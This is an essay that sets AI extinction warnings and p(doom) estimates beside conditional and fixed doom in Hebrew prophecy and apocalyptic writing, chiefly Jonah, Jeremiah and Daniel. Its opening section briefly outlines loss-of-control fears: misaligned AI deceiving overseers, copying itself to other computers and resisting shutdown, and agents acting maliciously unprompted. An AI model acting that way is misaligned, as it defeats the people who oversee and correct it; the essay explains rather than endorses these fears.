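# Conditional warning and fixed doom in AI extinction rhetoric

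## What AI extinction warnings claim, and four forms a statement of doom can take

An AI extinction warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Such warnings have come from scientists whose research made modern AI possible, executives and employees of the companies that build it, independent writers and, lately, politicians. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of those scientists, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026). Other experts think the danger is remote. Yann LeCun, who is as eminent in the field as Hinton, has called extinction by AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

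### What people fear

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad fears behind the warnings. One is misuse, in which people could use very capable AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or to cripple a country's infrastructure. The other is loss of control, in which the AI itself does the damage.

The argument for expecting loss of control starts with training. Engineers train an AI system on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can end up pursuing something other than what they wanted. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) defines alignment, the work of preventing this, as making AI systems behave in line with human values and intent. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system but dangerous in one that can deceive its overseers, copy itself to other computers and resist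 shutdown. With a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, nobody could count on outthinking it and taking back control. Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches people across most mental work, to come first.

Faster AI development makes all of this worse. AI companies already use AI in their research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes recursive self-improvement as AI building and improving its successors without human intervention. If that began, each generation might arrive before anyone understood the previous one.

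Losing control of AI and going extinct are separate events, and people who warn of one do not always predict the other. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at the AI company OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects that superintelligence without better alignment would mean permanent loss of control. In that case, he wrote, "most people could die", which stops short of extinction. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that present systems cannot cause a loss of control. Axios cites that finding alongside recent cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, acted maliciously and without human direction.

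### From a small circle to the Senate floor

The argument that AI could cause human extinction predates today's AI systems. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places Bostrom last in a series of slogans: "AI is impossible" in 1972, "AI is just automation" in 1973, "AI will solve all problems" in 1999 and "AI may kill us all" in 2014. It suggests that much of the debate may be about an imagined technology rather than the one engineers have built.

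By 2022 the worry had spread well beyond philosophers. Over a third of the AI researchers surveyed that year said AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this result to argue for international regulation. The worry drew public attention in May 2023, when Hinton left Google over his fears and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a short statement on extinction risk signed by many experts. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded that "we must take those warnings seriously". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) faults him for presenting the statement as the uniform view of experts when the field was deeply divided.

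Two 2025 publications renewed attention to AI extinction warnings: *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They also drew a persistent objection. Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two critics of the technology industry, argued that talk of a machine takeover distracts the public and regulators from the economic and computing power that a few companies are already gathering. *Humanity in the Age of AI* sides with them and ranks the observable problems of job losses and concentrated power above misaligned superintelligence, which it treats as speculative. Because the objection is about where attention should go, it could be right even if the extinction risk is real.

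In September 2026 the debate reached people who had never heard of it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. The company was weeks away from selling shares to the public, so some readers took this for a blunder and others for marketing. Axios pointed out that influential people in the field had expressed similar fears for years.

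US lawmakers reacted within days. By 11 September, a growing number wanted new AI rules, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), and Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026) reported alarm in both parties. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as a cyclical panic about data centres, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026).

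On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision, and that he considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable. Two days later Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" that threatened the existence of the human race, and said he would reintroduce his bill to ban superintelligence in January. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described Anthropic's step as a halt to development of its most advanced models, out of fear that humans could lose control, which is a much stronger claim than Ortutay reports. Sanders said he was not an expert himself and based his case on those who were, repeating Hinton's rough guess of 10 to 20 per cent,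 as Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* records.

### Prophets of which kind?

People who hear such warnings often describe them in religious terms. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, call the public voices of AI "AI prophets" and argue that they follow biblical patterns, mostly without knowing it, when they speak of doom and salvation. These patterns come from the prophets of the Hebrew Bible and from ancient Jewish apocalyptic writing, which the article treats largely together. This is adequate for explaining where the AI industry's authority comes from, which is the article's purpose, but less helpful to a listener who wants to know whether anything can still be done.

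The prophetic and apocalyptic traditions can differ sharply on whether disaster is avoidable. In the prophetic tradition, a speaker warns people of a disaster they can still avert by changing their conduct, as when Jonah proclaims the fall of Nineveh and the city repents and survives. In the apocalyptic tradition, a speaker reveals an end that is already fixed. So when somebody calls an AI warning a prophecy, readers need to know whether the person giving the warning presents the disaster as avoidable or settled.

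The answer depends partly on the form of the statement. Most statements about AI and extinction take one of four forms. The examples below are invented, and D stands for the disaster.

| Form | Example | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability estimate | "There is a 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity." | The probability of D is 0.2 |
| Conditional warning | "If companies build superintelligence before anyone can control it, AI will wipe out humanity." | If A, then D |
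| Flat prediction | "AI will wipe out humanity." | D |
| Fatalistic statement | "Whatever governments, companies or anyone else may do, AI will wipe out humanity." | For every action open to us, D |

### Probability estimates and p(doom)

In AI circles, p(doom) is a speaker's estimate of the overall probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number expresses a degree of belief. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer by the volunteer project AISafety.info, compares it to a bet on a match between two teams that have never met. Somebody who gives one team a 20 per cent chance of winning should be willing to bet against it at 4 to 1, even though there are no past results to count. There are none for extinction either, since humanity has never died out. The explainer also warns that the word "doom" can mislead. A p(doom) of 20 per cent is the probability that a catastrophe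 happens, not the probability that one is inevitable.

Published figures range from almost zero to almost certain. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99 per cent, with LeCun, at effectively zero, and finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety research worry least. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it. The figures are also hard to compare because speakers attach them to different events. Hubinger's covers extinction within ten years, while Amodei's 25 per cent was the chance that things go "really, really badly". Hinton does not defend the precision of his own number, and told CNN that anyone who gives one is "just making a wild guess".

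For the question of avoidable or settled doom, p(doom) has a more basic defect. It blends what AI would do under each course of action with what the speaker expects people to do:

$$P(D) = \sum_a P(a)\,P(D \mid a)$$

Here *a* stands for each course humanity might take, $P(a)$ is the chance that it takes that course, and $P(D \mid a)$ is the chance of disaster if it does. Suppose one speaker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that governments will halt the most dangerous work, and puts the risk at 2 per cent if they do and 38 per cent if they do not. This speaker's p(doom) is half of 2 plus half of 38, or 20 per cent. A second speaker also has a p(doom) of 20 per cent, but thinks the risk is the same whether governments act or not. So only the first speaker has reason to campaign for a halt to reduce the risk.

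Yudkowsky made the same complaint in a thread that the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces in full. He wrote that one wants "action-conditional doom", and that he would rather ask people for the smallest policy they think would prevent extinction. The post recommends splitting p(doom) into at least the risk of building superintelligence soon with present methods and the risk all things considered. Not all commenters were persuaded. One thought it perfectly reasonable to ask for a bottom-line estimate of AI takeover. Another predicted that people would quote an answer to the conditional question as a forecast of what will happen. The second worry seems well founded, since figures quickly lose their qualifications in news coverage.

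The physicist and writer Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, goes further and calls the whole concept misleading, since the outcome depends on choices that people can still make. He had begun to hear people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no effect on the number. This is one observer's report of private conversations, so it cannot show how common the habit is. But the arithmetic above shows how easily it could arise, because the single figure does not separate out the part that the speaker could change.

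### What a flat prediction leaves open

In a conditional warning, the speaker claims that a particular course of action will lead to disaster. Strictly, "if A, then disaster" leaves open what happens without A, so even someone who thinks disaster is inevitable could assert it. But listeners also take it to imply that dropping A would prevent the disaster or make it less likely, and without that implication there would be little point in warning anybody.

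The grammar of a flat prediction doesn't show which form it takes. "The milk is going to boil over," said to someone standing by the stove, means that it will boil over unless she turns down the heat. A man who has just locked himself out of his flat could say the same words to a neighbour as a forecast. Somebody inside could turn down the heat, but he expects that nobody will get there in time. A third speaker might believe that the stove cannot be turned down at all.

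The sentence "AI will wipe out humanity" can mean three things. The speaker may mean "unless we change course". She may be predicting that people could change course but won't, which is gloomy but still treats extinction as avoidable. Or she may think extinction will happen whatever people do, which is fatalistic. Only the context can show which she means: what she asks for, whom she addresses, and what she says elsewhere about ways to avoid extinction.

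Fatalistic statements are also ambiguous, because the words "open to us" don't specify who "us" is or which period is meant. A software engineer may be right that nothing she does alone will alter the outcome, while a treaty between governments still could. A course that is open this year may be closed in ten years, so a person can issue a conditional warning today and later declare the case hopeless without changing principles.

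### Determinism is not fatalism

Fatalism is the view that the outcome will be the same whatever people do. People often confuse it with determinism, the view that earlier causes settle every event. In the case of the pan of milk, a determinist holds that earlier causes, such as how tired the woman by the stove is and whether she heard the shout, settle whether she reaches for the knob. Her action is still one of the causes of what happens to the milk. If she reaches for the knob, the milk stays in the pan because she did, and it would have boiled over if she hadn't. A fatalist holds that the milk boils over whether she reaches for the knob or not.

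A determinist can therefore warn people about AI without contradicting herself, because she thinks the warning may help cause the decisions that prevent the disaster. She can even hold that the outcome is already settled, as long as she recognizes that people's decisions may be part of what settles it. The mistake is to infer that what anyone does makes no difference. If the woman at the stove reasoned that way, the milk would boil over partly because of her reasoning.

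## Conditional doom in the Hebrew Bible: Jonah and Nineveh

Prophets in ancient Israel claimed to speak for God, and they did more than predict events. Davis and Musser, in *Prophecy, Interpretation, and Social Criticism*, describe their main public task as interpreting their own society and time from God's point of view, which often meant pronouncing judgment on a king or a whole people. A prophet who announced a disaster therefore usually blamed it on something the hearers were doing, but it was not always clear whether they could still escape by stopping. In the story of Jonah, the people of Nineveh can escape this way, although nobody tells them so.

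### The reluctant prophet

God orders Jonah to go to Nineveh, a great city of the Assyrian empire, and cry out against its wickedness (Jonah 1:1–2). Jonah boards a ship going the other way (1:3). God sends a storm, and while the foreign sailors pray to their gods, Jonah sleeps below deck. The captain wakes him and tells him to pray too, since perhaps his god will spare them (1:6). The sailors cast lots to find out who is to blame, the lot falls on Jonah, and he tells them to throw him overboard. They try to row ashore first, but when that fails they throw him in, and the sea calms. A great fish swallows him and three days later vomits him onto dry land (1:7–2:10).

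God repeats the order, and this time Jonah goes. He walks a day's journey into the city and announces, "Yet forty days and Nineveh shall be overthrown!" (3:4). The whole message is five words in Hebrew. Yates (2016), in *The “Weeping Prophet” and “Pouting Prophet” in Dialogue*, notes that Jonah does not name the god who sent him, accuse the Ninevites of anything, call on them to repent or offer them mercy. Yates suspects, following another scholar, that Jonah hoped they would dismiss the message as nonsense.

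The Ninevites believe Jonah at once. The king sits down in ashes, orders people and animals to fast and wear sackcloth, and tells everyone to give up violence. "Who knows," he says, God may yet relent and let them live (3:9). God sees that they have turned from their evil ways, relents, and spares the city (3:10).

Jonah is furious. He tells God that he ran away because he knew that God was merciful, slow to anger and inclined to relent (4:2). Then he asks to die. He sits down outside the city to see what will happen to it, and God grows a plant to shade him, then sends a worm to kill the plant. Jonah grieves for it, and the book ends with God asking whether he himself should not care about Nineveh, with its more than 120,000 people and many animals (4:5–11).

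Jonah announced Nineveh's destruction without an "if" or an "unless", so it reads as a flat prediction. But his later complaint shows that he had believed all along that the Ninevites could escape, and that he left this out because he did not want them to.

The book of Jonah is poor evidence of how a real city responded to a warning, but better evidence of what its writers thought an announcement of doom was for. No known Assyrian record mentions the mass repentance it describes, and Yates reads Jonah as a parody of a prophet, who fails at everything Moses and Jeremiah do well. According to Yates, scholars tend to date the book's final form to after the Jewish exile in Babylon in the sixth century BCE, and some put it as late as the third century.

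### Turning, relenting and overthrowing

The account of Nineveh's escape depends on two Hebrew verbs. *Shuv* means to turn or return, and is the usual word for repenting, in the sense of turning from a bad course. *Naham* is harder to translate. Marsh (2018), in a doctoral thesis on the two verbs in Jeremiah, notes that English Bibles most often translate it as "comfort", but use "relent", "reconsider" or "change of mind" where God holds back a punishment. In Jeremiah, *shuv* usually has a human subject, while *naham* usually has God as its subject.

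The Hebrew word *ra'ah* can mean either the evil people do or the calamity that falls on them. It links the two verbs in Jonah 3:10, where the Ninevites turn from their *ra'ah* and God relents of the *ra'ah* he had planned. English translations often use two different words, which hides how closely the writer matches God's response to the Ninevites' conduct.

Theologians have long disputed whether God can literally change his mind. In 1 Samuel 15, God regrets making Saul king (15:11 and 15:35), yet the prophet Samuel insists that God, unlike a human being, does not change his mind (15:29). Some theologians therefore treat God's relenting as a figure of speech that describes God in human terms. Marsh argues that the language loses its purpose unless readers take it at least partly literally.

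Warnings make sense whether God fixed history in advance or can change his plans. Richard Pratt, a Reformed theologian, holds that God decreed the whole course of history, but also decreed that much of it would come about through people's free choices. This is a religious form of the determinism in the example of the woman at the stove. On this view, Nineveh's survival was settled, partly by the city's repentance. Udd, by contrast, argues in *Prediction and Foreknowledge in Ezekiel’s Prophecy Against Tyre* that God is sometimes willing to adjust a plan he has already announced. Pratt and Udd can both say that Nineveh survived because it repented, unlike a fatalist.

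The verb in Jonah's announcement, *haphakh*, is ambiguous. It means to overturn, and Genesis 19 uses it for God's destruction of Sodom and Gomorrah. But it can also mean to change or transform, as when Samuel tells Saul that he will turn into a different man (1 Samuel 10:6). Some readers have therefore found a second meaning in Jonah's words, that Nineveh would reform in forty days, and in that sense the prediction came true. In the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 89b), Jonah himself is unsure whether the city will be overturned for good or for ill.

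This reading does not explain the plot, though the wordplay may well be deliberate. The narrator reports that God gave up a calamity he had declared, so the declaration was a threat. The king of Nineveh also takes it as one, and Jonah would have had no reason to be angry if he had predicted a moral improvement.

### A rule that runs in both directions

Jeremiah, who preached in Jerusalem in the decades before the Babylonians destroyed it in the 580s BCE, states the same idea as a general rule. God sends him to watch a potter, who reshapes the clay into something else when a pot goes wrong (Jeremiah 18:1–4). God then says that he treats nations in a similar way. If he announces that he will destroy a nation and it turns from its evil, he will relent (18:7–8). If he announces that he will build up a nation and it does evil, he will reconsider the good he promised (18:9–10).

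Talbert (2026), in *A Royal Fellowship of Death*, compares the first half of the rule with Jonah 3 and finds the same vocabulary, including the two verbs and the double-meaning noun. He calls Nineveh the classic example of the rule. For the second half he points to the priest Eli, whose family God had promised a permanent priesthood. Eli honoured his corrupt sons above God, and God withdrew the promise (1 Samuel 2:27–30). So an announcement of good fortune can also have an unstated condition. The rule covers any nation, and Yates finds that Jeremiah 18 and Jonah 3 are the only passages to extend this exchange of repentance and relenting beyond Israel and Judah.

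Right after the lesson of the potter, God tells Jeremiah to warn the people of Judah and call on them to turn. They answer that it is "hopeless" and that they will carry on with their own plans (18:11–12). This is close to fatalism, but it sounds more like an excuse than a belief, because they have just heard that the future depends on them and do not want it to.

The prophet Ezekiel hears a sadder version from Judeans whom the Babylonians had deported. They say that their sins are already destroying them, and ask how they can live (Ezekiel 33:10). God replies that he takes no pleasure in the death of the wicked, and urges them to turn from their ways (33:11).

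This exchange follows Ezekiel's comparison of a prophet with a watchman. A town at war posts a man to watch for the enemy. If he blows the horn and somebody ignores it, that person is responsible for his own death. If the watchman sees the enemy and keeps quiet, the townsman still dies, but God holds the watchman accountable (33:2–6). God then gives Ezekiel the watchman's job (33:7–9). He has done his duty once he sounds the alarm, even if nobody listens. By this standard Jonah failed when he boarded the ship and did the minimum when he reached Nineveh.

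A few verses later, Ezekiel gives the clearest explanation in the Hebrew Bible of how a prophecy stated without a condition can still have one. God says that even when he has told a wicked person "you will surely die", that person will live if he turns from his sin and puts right what he has done (33:14–15). Likewise, a good person whom God has told that he will live will die if he turns to sin (33:13). Ezekiel thus applies to individuals the rule that Jeremiah applied to nations. Soon afterwards a refugee brings the exiles news that Jerusalem has fallen (33:21). They could still save their own lives by turning from sin, but it was too late to save the city.

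### How can an unconditional sentence work as a warning?

Philosophers of language distinguish what a speaker's words mean from what the speaker does in saying them. The same words can describe, warn, promise or order. J. L. Austin, who developed this theory of speech acts in the 1950s, also separated the act from its effect on the listener, since a speaker may warn somebody without alarming her. Biblical scholars have used these distinctions to ask what the prophets were doing when they announced disaster.

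Chisholm (2007), in *Making Sense of Prophecy*, divides predictions into two kinds. A "performative" prediction announces God's intentions unconditionally and sets in motion the events that fulfil it. A "dynamic" prediction announces them conditionally, usually without stating the condition, to move the hearers to change. A dynamic announcement of judgment is therefore meant to prevent its own fulfilment. Chisholm wrote in 2007 that the prophets' predictions were "often (usually?)" dynamic, and Chisholm (2011), in *Israel’s Retreat and the Failure of Prophecy in 2 Kings 3*, makes the claim without the question mark.

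Walter Houston (1993), in *What Did the Prophets Think They Were Doing?*, offers a different account, which Chisholm quotes at length. He compares an oracle of judgment to a verdict. A judge who condemns a prisoner makes him guilty in the eyes of the law, rather than predicting that he will be, because the legal system gives her words that power. Houston argues that the oracle likewise puts its hearers under condemnation. They are condemned from that moment, but the condemnation can still be lifted, as a prisoner's can by a pardon, so they may sensibly mourn and plead for mercy at the same time.

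Chisholm treats Houston as an ally, since both think that an announced judgment can change, but they explain the missing "unless" differently. Chisholm thinks the judgment has an unstated condition that the hearers must supply, while Houston thinks it can be as unconditional as it sounds and that the hearers' hope is to appeal to God.

The king of Nineveh fits Houston's account better. He does not reason that the city has met the terms and is safe. He says "who knows", which is how a condemned man talks about a pardon. The same Hebrew phrase appears in the story of King David's newborn son. The prophet Nathan tells David, without any condition, that the child will die. David fasts and pleads, and explains afterwards that he had thought, who knows, God might be gracious (2 Samuel 12:14–22). The child dies anyway. Talbert collects several cases of this kind, and the results vary a good deal:

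| Passage | Announcement | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonah 3 | Nineveh will fall in forty days | The city fasts and gives up violence | God spares the city |
| Numbers 14 | God will destroy Israel and start again with Moses | Moses pleads for the people | The nation survives, but that generation dies in the desert |
| 1 Kings 21 | God will cut off King Ahab's descendants | Ahab fasts and mourns | God waits until Ahab is dead |
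| 2 Samuel 12 | David's newborn son will die | David fasts and pleads | The child dies |

The hearers still need some reason to think that an appeal is worth making. Talbert suggests that the Ninevites could have reasoned that God would not have given them forty days, or warned them at all, if he meant to destroy them regardless. Custom may also have given them a reason. Tiemeyer (2005), in *Prophecy as a Way of Cancelling Prophecy*, compared biblical prophecy with predictions from Mesopotamia, the region to which Nineveh belonged, and found that people in neither culture treated a bad prediction as final. They could do penance, drop the plan that the prediction concerned, or perform a ritual to cancel the prediction. An audience with those habits would hear "Nineveh shall be overthrown" as something they could still try to change. A modern audience may lack those habits and could take the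 same form of words to mean that nothing can be done.

Sometimes a prophet gives the same warning both with and without a condition. In Jeremiah 34:2–5 Jeremiah tells Zedekiah, the last king of Judah, that Babylon will take and burn his city and that he will die in peace, with no "if" connecting the two. In chapter 38 Jeremiah tells him that if he surrenders, he and his family will live and the city will not burn, but if he refuses, it will (38:17–18). Zedekiah did not surrender, and the Babylonians burned Jerusalem. Chisholm uses the later passage to show that the earlier one was conditional too.

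This method can be taken too far. Ezekiel prophesied that the Babylonian king Nebuchadnezzar would sack the port of Tyre. Nebuchadnezzar besieged it for thirteen years without destroying it, and Ezekiel later acknowledged that he and his army had got nothing from the campaign (29:17–18). Chisholm proposes that God relented because Tyre submitted to Babylon. When a prophecy against Egypt also seems to have failed, he suggests that circumstances "unknown to us" made God lenient. The narrator of Jonah gives the reason for the change, whereas here the scholar has to imagine one. An unstated condition used this way could account for any failed prediction, so it explains little.

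Talbert accepts Chisholm's principle but applies it more narrowly. He finds that announced judgments in the Bible are averted only when the people under threat repent or someone else pleads for them. He therefore rejects Chisholm's use of the principle to explain other mismatches between prophecy and outcome, such as the prophecy that King Josiah would die in peace, when he died of a battle wound. Both men write as conservative Protestants who expect the Bible to be reliable, which gives them a motive to favor implied conditions, since these turn some apparent errors into warnings that worked. That motive doesn't make them wrong about Nineveh.

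### When it was too late

Some prophetic announcements leave no room for appeal. The book of Amos, set in the northern kingdom of Israel in the eighth century BCE, describes a series of visions. In the first two, God shows Amos a plague of locusts and a fire, and relents each time when Amos begs him to stop (7:1–6). In the third, God says that he will spare Israel no longer (7:8). In the fourth, he shows Amos a basket of summer fruit and declares that the end has come for his people (8:2), a play on the similar-sounding Hebrew words *qayits*, "summer fruit", and *qets*, "end". Amos does not plead after either vision. Assyria destroyed the kingdom in about 722 BCE.

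The sequence can support either side. God relented twice before he stopped, so relenting was possible but had a limit. Elsewhere in the book, Amos tells the same people to seek good, because "perhaps" God will be gracious to those who remain (5:15).

In Isaiah's commission, God sends him to make the people's hearts dull and their ears heavy, so that they will not understand, turn (*shuv*) and be healed (Isaiah 6:9–10). Taken at face value, the preaching is meant to prevent the response that saved Nineveh. The ancient Greek translators softened the verse to say that the people's hearts had already grown dull. Many modern readers suppose that Isaiah, or an editor, was looking back on years of failure and describing them as if God had intended them all along. That may be right, but it is a guess about the passage's origin, and the wording remains difficult. The book's first chapter also makes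 a plain conditional offer that the people will prosper if they obey and die by the sword if they refuse (1:19–20).

The book of Jeremiah contains both conditional warning and fixed doom within a few verses. In a sermon at the Jerusalem temple, the prophet promises that the people may stay in their land if they treat one another justly and stop worshipping other gods (7:3–7). He then says that they have refused to listen and that God will throw them out (7:13–15), and God forbids him to pray for them (7:16). God later repeats the ban (11:14) and says that even Moses and Samuel could not change his mind (15:1) and that he is tired of relenting (15:6).

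Pratt infers from the ban that prayer usually had a chance, since forbidding it would otherwise have been pointless. Talbert objects that Jeremiah's prayers could not have worked by then, and that God had withdrawn the offer. The two claims are compatible, since prayer may normally have had a chance but lost it in this case. Talbert concludes that a prophecy with an explicit "if" can become unconditional in practice. He thinks the condition was still worth stating, because individuals could put themselves right with God even when the nation could not escape.

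The ban on prayer did not end every chance of escape. Jeremiah made his offer to Zedekiah long afterward, during the final siege. By then Judah could not avoid defeat, but its king could still decide whether the city burned.

The Babylonians and Medes sacked Nineveh in 612 BCE. Jonah's story is set in the eighth century, so any reprieve lasted more than a hundred years. The book of Nahum is largely a poem about the city's destruction. If scholars are right to date the book of Jonah after the exile, its first readers knew that Nineveh had fallen, and that Assyria had wiped out the northern kingdom after God spared the city.

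Nineveh was sacked in 612 BCE, long after the forty-day deadline in Jonah's oracle, so the sack doesn't fulfil it. It also doesn't show that the repentance was useless, since several generations lived and died in the meantime. Yates describes the repentance as shallow, without any lasting change of religion, and sees God's response as a sign of how little God asks. Chisholm prefers to call such a prophecy provisionally cancelled, because the danger returns if the people go back to their old conduct. He bases this mainly on Micah's oracle against Jerusalem, which went unfulfilled for a century before the Babylonians destroyed the city.

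### Did the prophets want repentance?

Scholars have long disagreed about whether the prophets of judgment were trying to change their hearers or announcing a fate that was already fixed. Jeremiah is a good book for studying this disagreement because it includes the temple sermon twice, in chapters 7 and 26. Bentall (2017) surveys the main explanations for the sermon's mixture of conditional and fixed judgments in *Jeremiah's Temple Sermon and the Hermeneutics of Tradition*.

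One account, which he associates with Else Holt, is biographical. Early in his career Jeremiah believed that the nation might repent, and after years of failure he announced that the chance had gone. This is the simplest account, and it matches the order of events in chapter 7. But it assumes that the book preserves the order of events in the prophet's life, and many scholars doubt that it does.

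Winfried Thiel argues that Jeremiah's original oracle against the temple was unconditional, and that later editors influenced by the book of Deuteronomy reworked it into a choice between two paths. If these editors worked after Jerusalem had fallen, as scholars commonly suppose, the condition came too late to save the city. Survivors could still learn from it who was to blame for the disaster and how to behave from then on.

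Carolyn Sharp finds two rival groups behind the book of Jeremiah, both claiming the prophet's authority after Babylon's first deportation of Judeans in 597 BCE. Those who stayed in Judah said total destruction was coming. Those in exile argued that repentance could still limit it, and expected their own community to be restored. If Sharp is right, the dispute over whether doom was settled or avoidable is older than the finished book, and each position served the interests of the people who held it.

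Bentall thinks Sharp's argument is circular because she uses her theory of two groups to decide where the text is disjointed, then counts those places as evidence for the theory. He reads both versions of the sermon as a conditional message meant to bring about repentance, with the threats as part of the persuasion. His reading makes sense of the text as it stands, but it can't show what Jeremiah himself said.

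Chapter 26 is relevant whichever theory is right. God tells Jeremiah to warn that if the people do not listen, the temple will end up like Shiloh, an earlier shrine that lay in ruins (26:4–6). His accusers leave out the condition when they seize him and demand to know why he has prophesied that the temple will be like Shiloh (26:9). Some scholars attribute the difference to careless editing or separate authors. Read as a story, though, it is a believable account of how a hostile audience turns a warning into a prophecy of doom by repeating it. Jeremiah defends himself by restating the condition: change your ways, and God will relent (26:13). The officials and the people decide that he does not deserve to die.

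On the larger dispute, Houston argues that a single oracle can both condemn and prompt repentance, so scholars need not choose one purpose for it. This seems the best account of announcements like Jonah's, whose outcome depended on the hearers' response and God's mercy. It doesn't cover Amos's fourth vision or the ban on Jeremiah's prayers for the people, where God rules out mercy as part of the message.

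### What makes a warning prophetic

The Hebrew prophets did not always speak in the prophetic mode, in which the announced disaster can still be avoided. Jonah does at Nineveh, and so does Jeremiah when he offers Zedekiah the choice of surrender. Amos does not in his vision of the basket of summer fruit, because by then nothing the kingdom does will save it. A speaker can also switch between conditional and fixed doom, as Jeremiah does within a single chapter.

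A conditional warning makes sense only if the disaster depends on how people behave and they have time to change. Nineveh had forty days, and Zedekiah had until the Babylonians broke through the wall.

These warnings vary in almost every other way. The prophet may state the condition, as Jeremiah does at the temple, or leave it out, as Jonah does. He may long for his hearers to escape or, like Jonah, hope that they won't. A whole city, one king or a man praying for others may be able to avert the disaster. They may avert it completely, partly or only for a time, and they may act without being sure of success, as the king of Nineveh does when he says "who knows".

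A conditional warning that omits its "unless" looks just like a prediction of a fixed end, and the Hebrew Bible contains both. Chisholm excludes the visions in Daniel from his account of conditional prophecy, and Talbert holds that the succession of empires foreseen in Daniel does not depend on anyone's repentance.

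## Fixed doom in apocalyptic writing, and Buber's contrast with prophecy

The visions in Daniel are an early example of apocalypse, a kind of writing named after the Greek word for an unveiling. In a typical apocalypse, an angel shows a human visionary things he could not have discovered himself, often including how the present age will end. *Apocalypse*, an encyclopedia overview, dates the main Jewish and Christian examples from the Hellenistic period to the early Middle Ages. It uses "apocalypticism" for similar ideas in other kinds of writing. In popular usage, that word covers any belief in a coming global catastrophe, but *Apocalypticism* (2021), a dictionary entry by CenSAMM, a research centre that studies apocalyptic movements, notes that people traditionally saw the destruction as part of a divine plan.

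In two Jewish apocalypses, Daniel and 4 Ezra, the visionary raises the possibility that human conduct might affect the timetable of the end, and an angel answers that the timetable is fixed.

### The timetables of Daniel and 4 Ezra

The hero of the book of Daniel is a Jewish exile at the court of Babylon in the sixth century BCE. Most scholars date the visions in chapters 7 to 12 to the 160s BCE, when Antiochus IV, who ruled Judea from Syria, banned Jewish religious practice and desecrated the Jerusalem temple. If they are right, the first readers were living through a persecution that the book presents Daniel as foreseeing four centuries earlier.

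In chapter 9 Daniel reads Jeremiah's prediction that Jerusalem would lie in ruins for seventy years. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, like the king of Nineveh, confesses his people's sins and begs God not to delay (9:3–19). The angel Gabriel tells him that the answer went out as soon as he began to pray (9:23). God has decreed seventy "weeks" for the people and their city (9:24), which interpreters usually take as weeks of years, or 490 years. Gabriel divides them into seven, sixty-two and one. Halfway through the last week a ruler stops the temple sacrifices, and he continues until the end God has decreed overtakes him (9:25–27).

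Under Jeremiah's rule about nations, such repentance could persuade God to relent. Here Daniel receives an explanation, but the dates don't change. The prayer fits the answer so poorly that some scholars think an editor inserted it.

Daniel 11 predicts a long series of wars between kings of the north and south, which historians can match in some detail to the rulers of Syria and Egypt after Alexander the Great. The last is an arrogant king, usually identified as Antiochus, who exalts himself above every god. He will prosper until the period of wrath is over, "for what is determined shall be done" (11:36). His fall is also fixed in advance, and will come "not by human hands" (8:25). The chapter places his death in Palestine, but Antiochus died in Persia in 164 BCE, so scholars think the writer finished shortly before then.

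A Jewish writer wrote 4 Ezra around 100 CE, a generation after the Romans destroyed Jerusalem. He writes as Ezra, a Jew in Babylon after the city's earlier destruction, who asks the angel Uriel why God lets wicked nations crush his people and how long it will go on. Uriel says that the souls of the righteous dead also asked how long they must wait. They learned that the end will come when there are enough people like them, because God has weighed the age, measured and numbered its times, and will not act until the measure is full (4:35–37).

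Ezra then wonders whether the sins of the living are delaying the reward of the righteous (4:38–39). Uriel tells him to ask a pregnant woman whether she can keep the child inside her once her nine months are complete (4:40–41). So sin cannot delay the end, and presumably repentance cannot hurry it. Later a voice tells Ezra that nine and a half of the age's twelve parts have passed (14:11).

### What readers can do when the end is fixed

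In both books, what readers do still matters. In Daniel, those loyal to God stand firm while others give in, and the wise teach many, although some of the wise will die for it (11:32–35). The angel says that the wise will understand these events and the wicked will not (12:10), and he calls anyone who holds out for 1,335 days happy (12:12). Antiochus's subjects could also fight him, as the Maccabees did, but Daniel 11 mentions only that the persecuted will receive "a little help" (11:34), which many scholars take as a lukewarm reference to that revolt.

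The reason for holding out is that many of the dead will rise, some to everlasting life and others to shame (12:2). Loyalty affects what happens to the loyal, though it will not bring the king down any sooner. The timetable also helps, because people may be more willing to bear a persecution they think has three years left than one they expect to last for ever.

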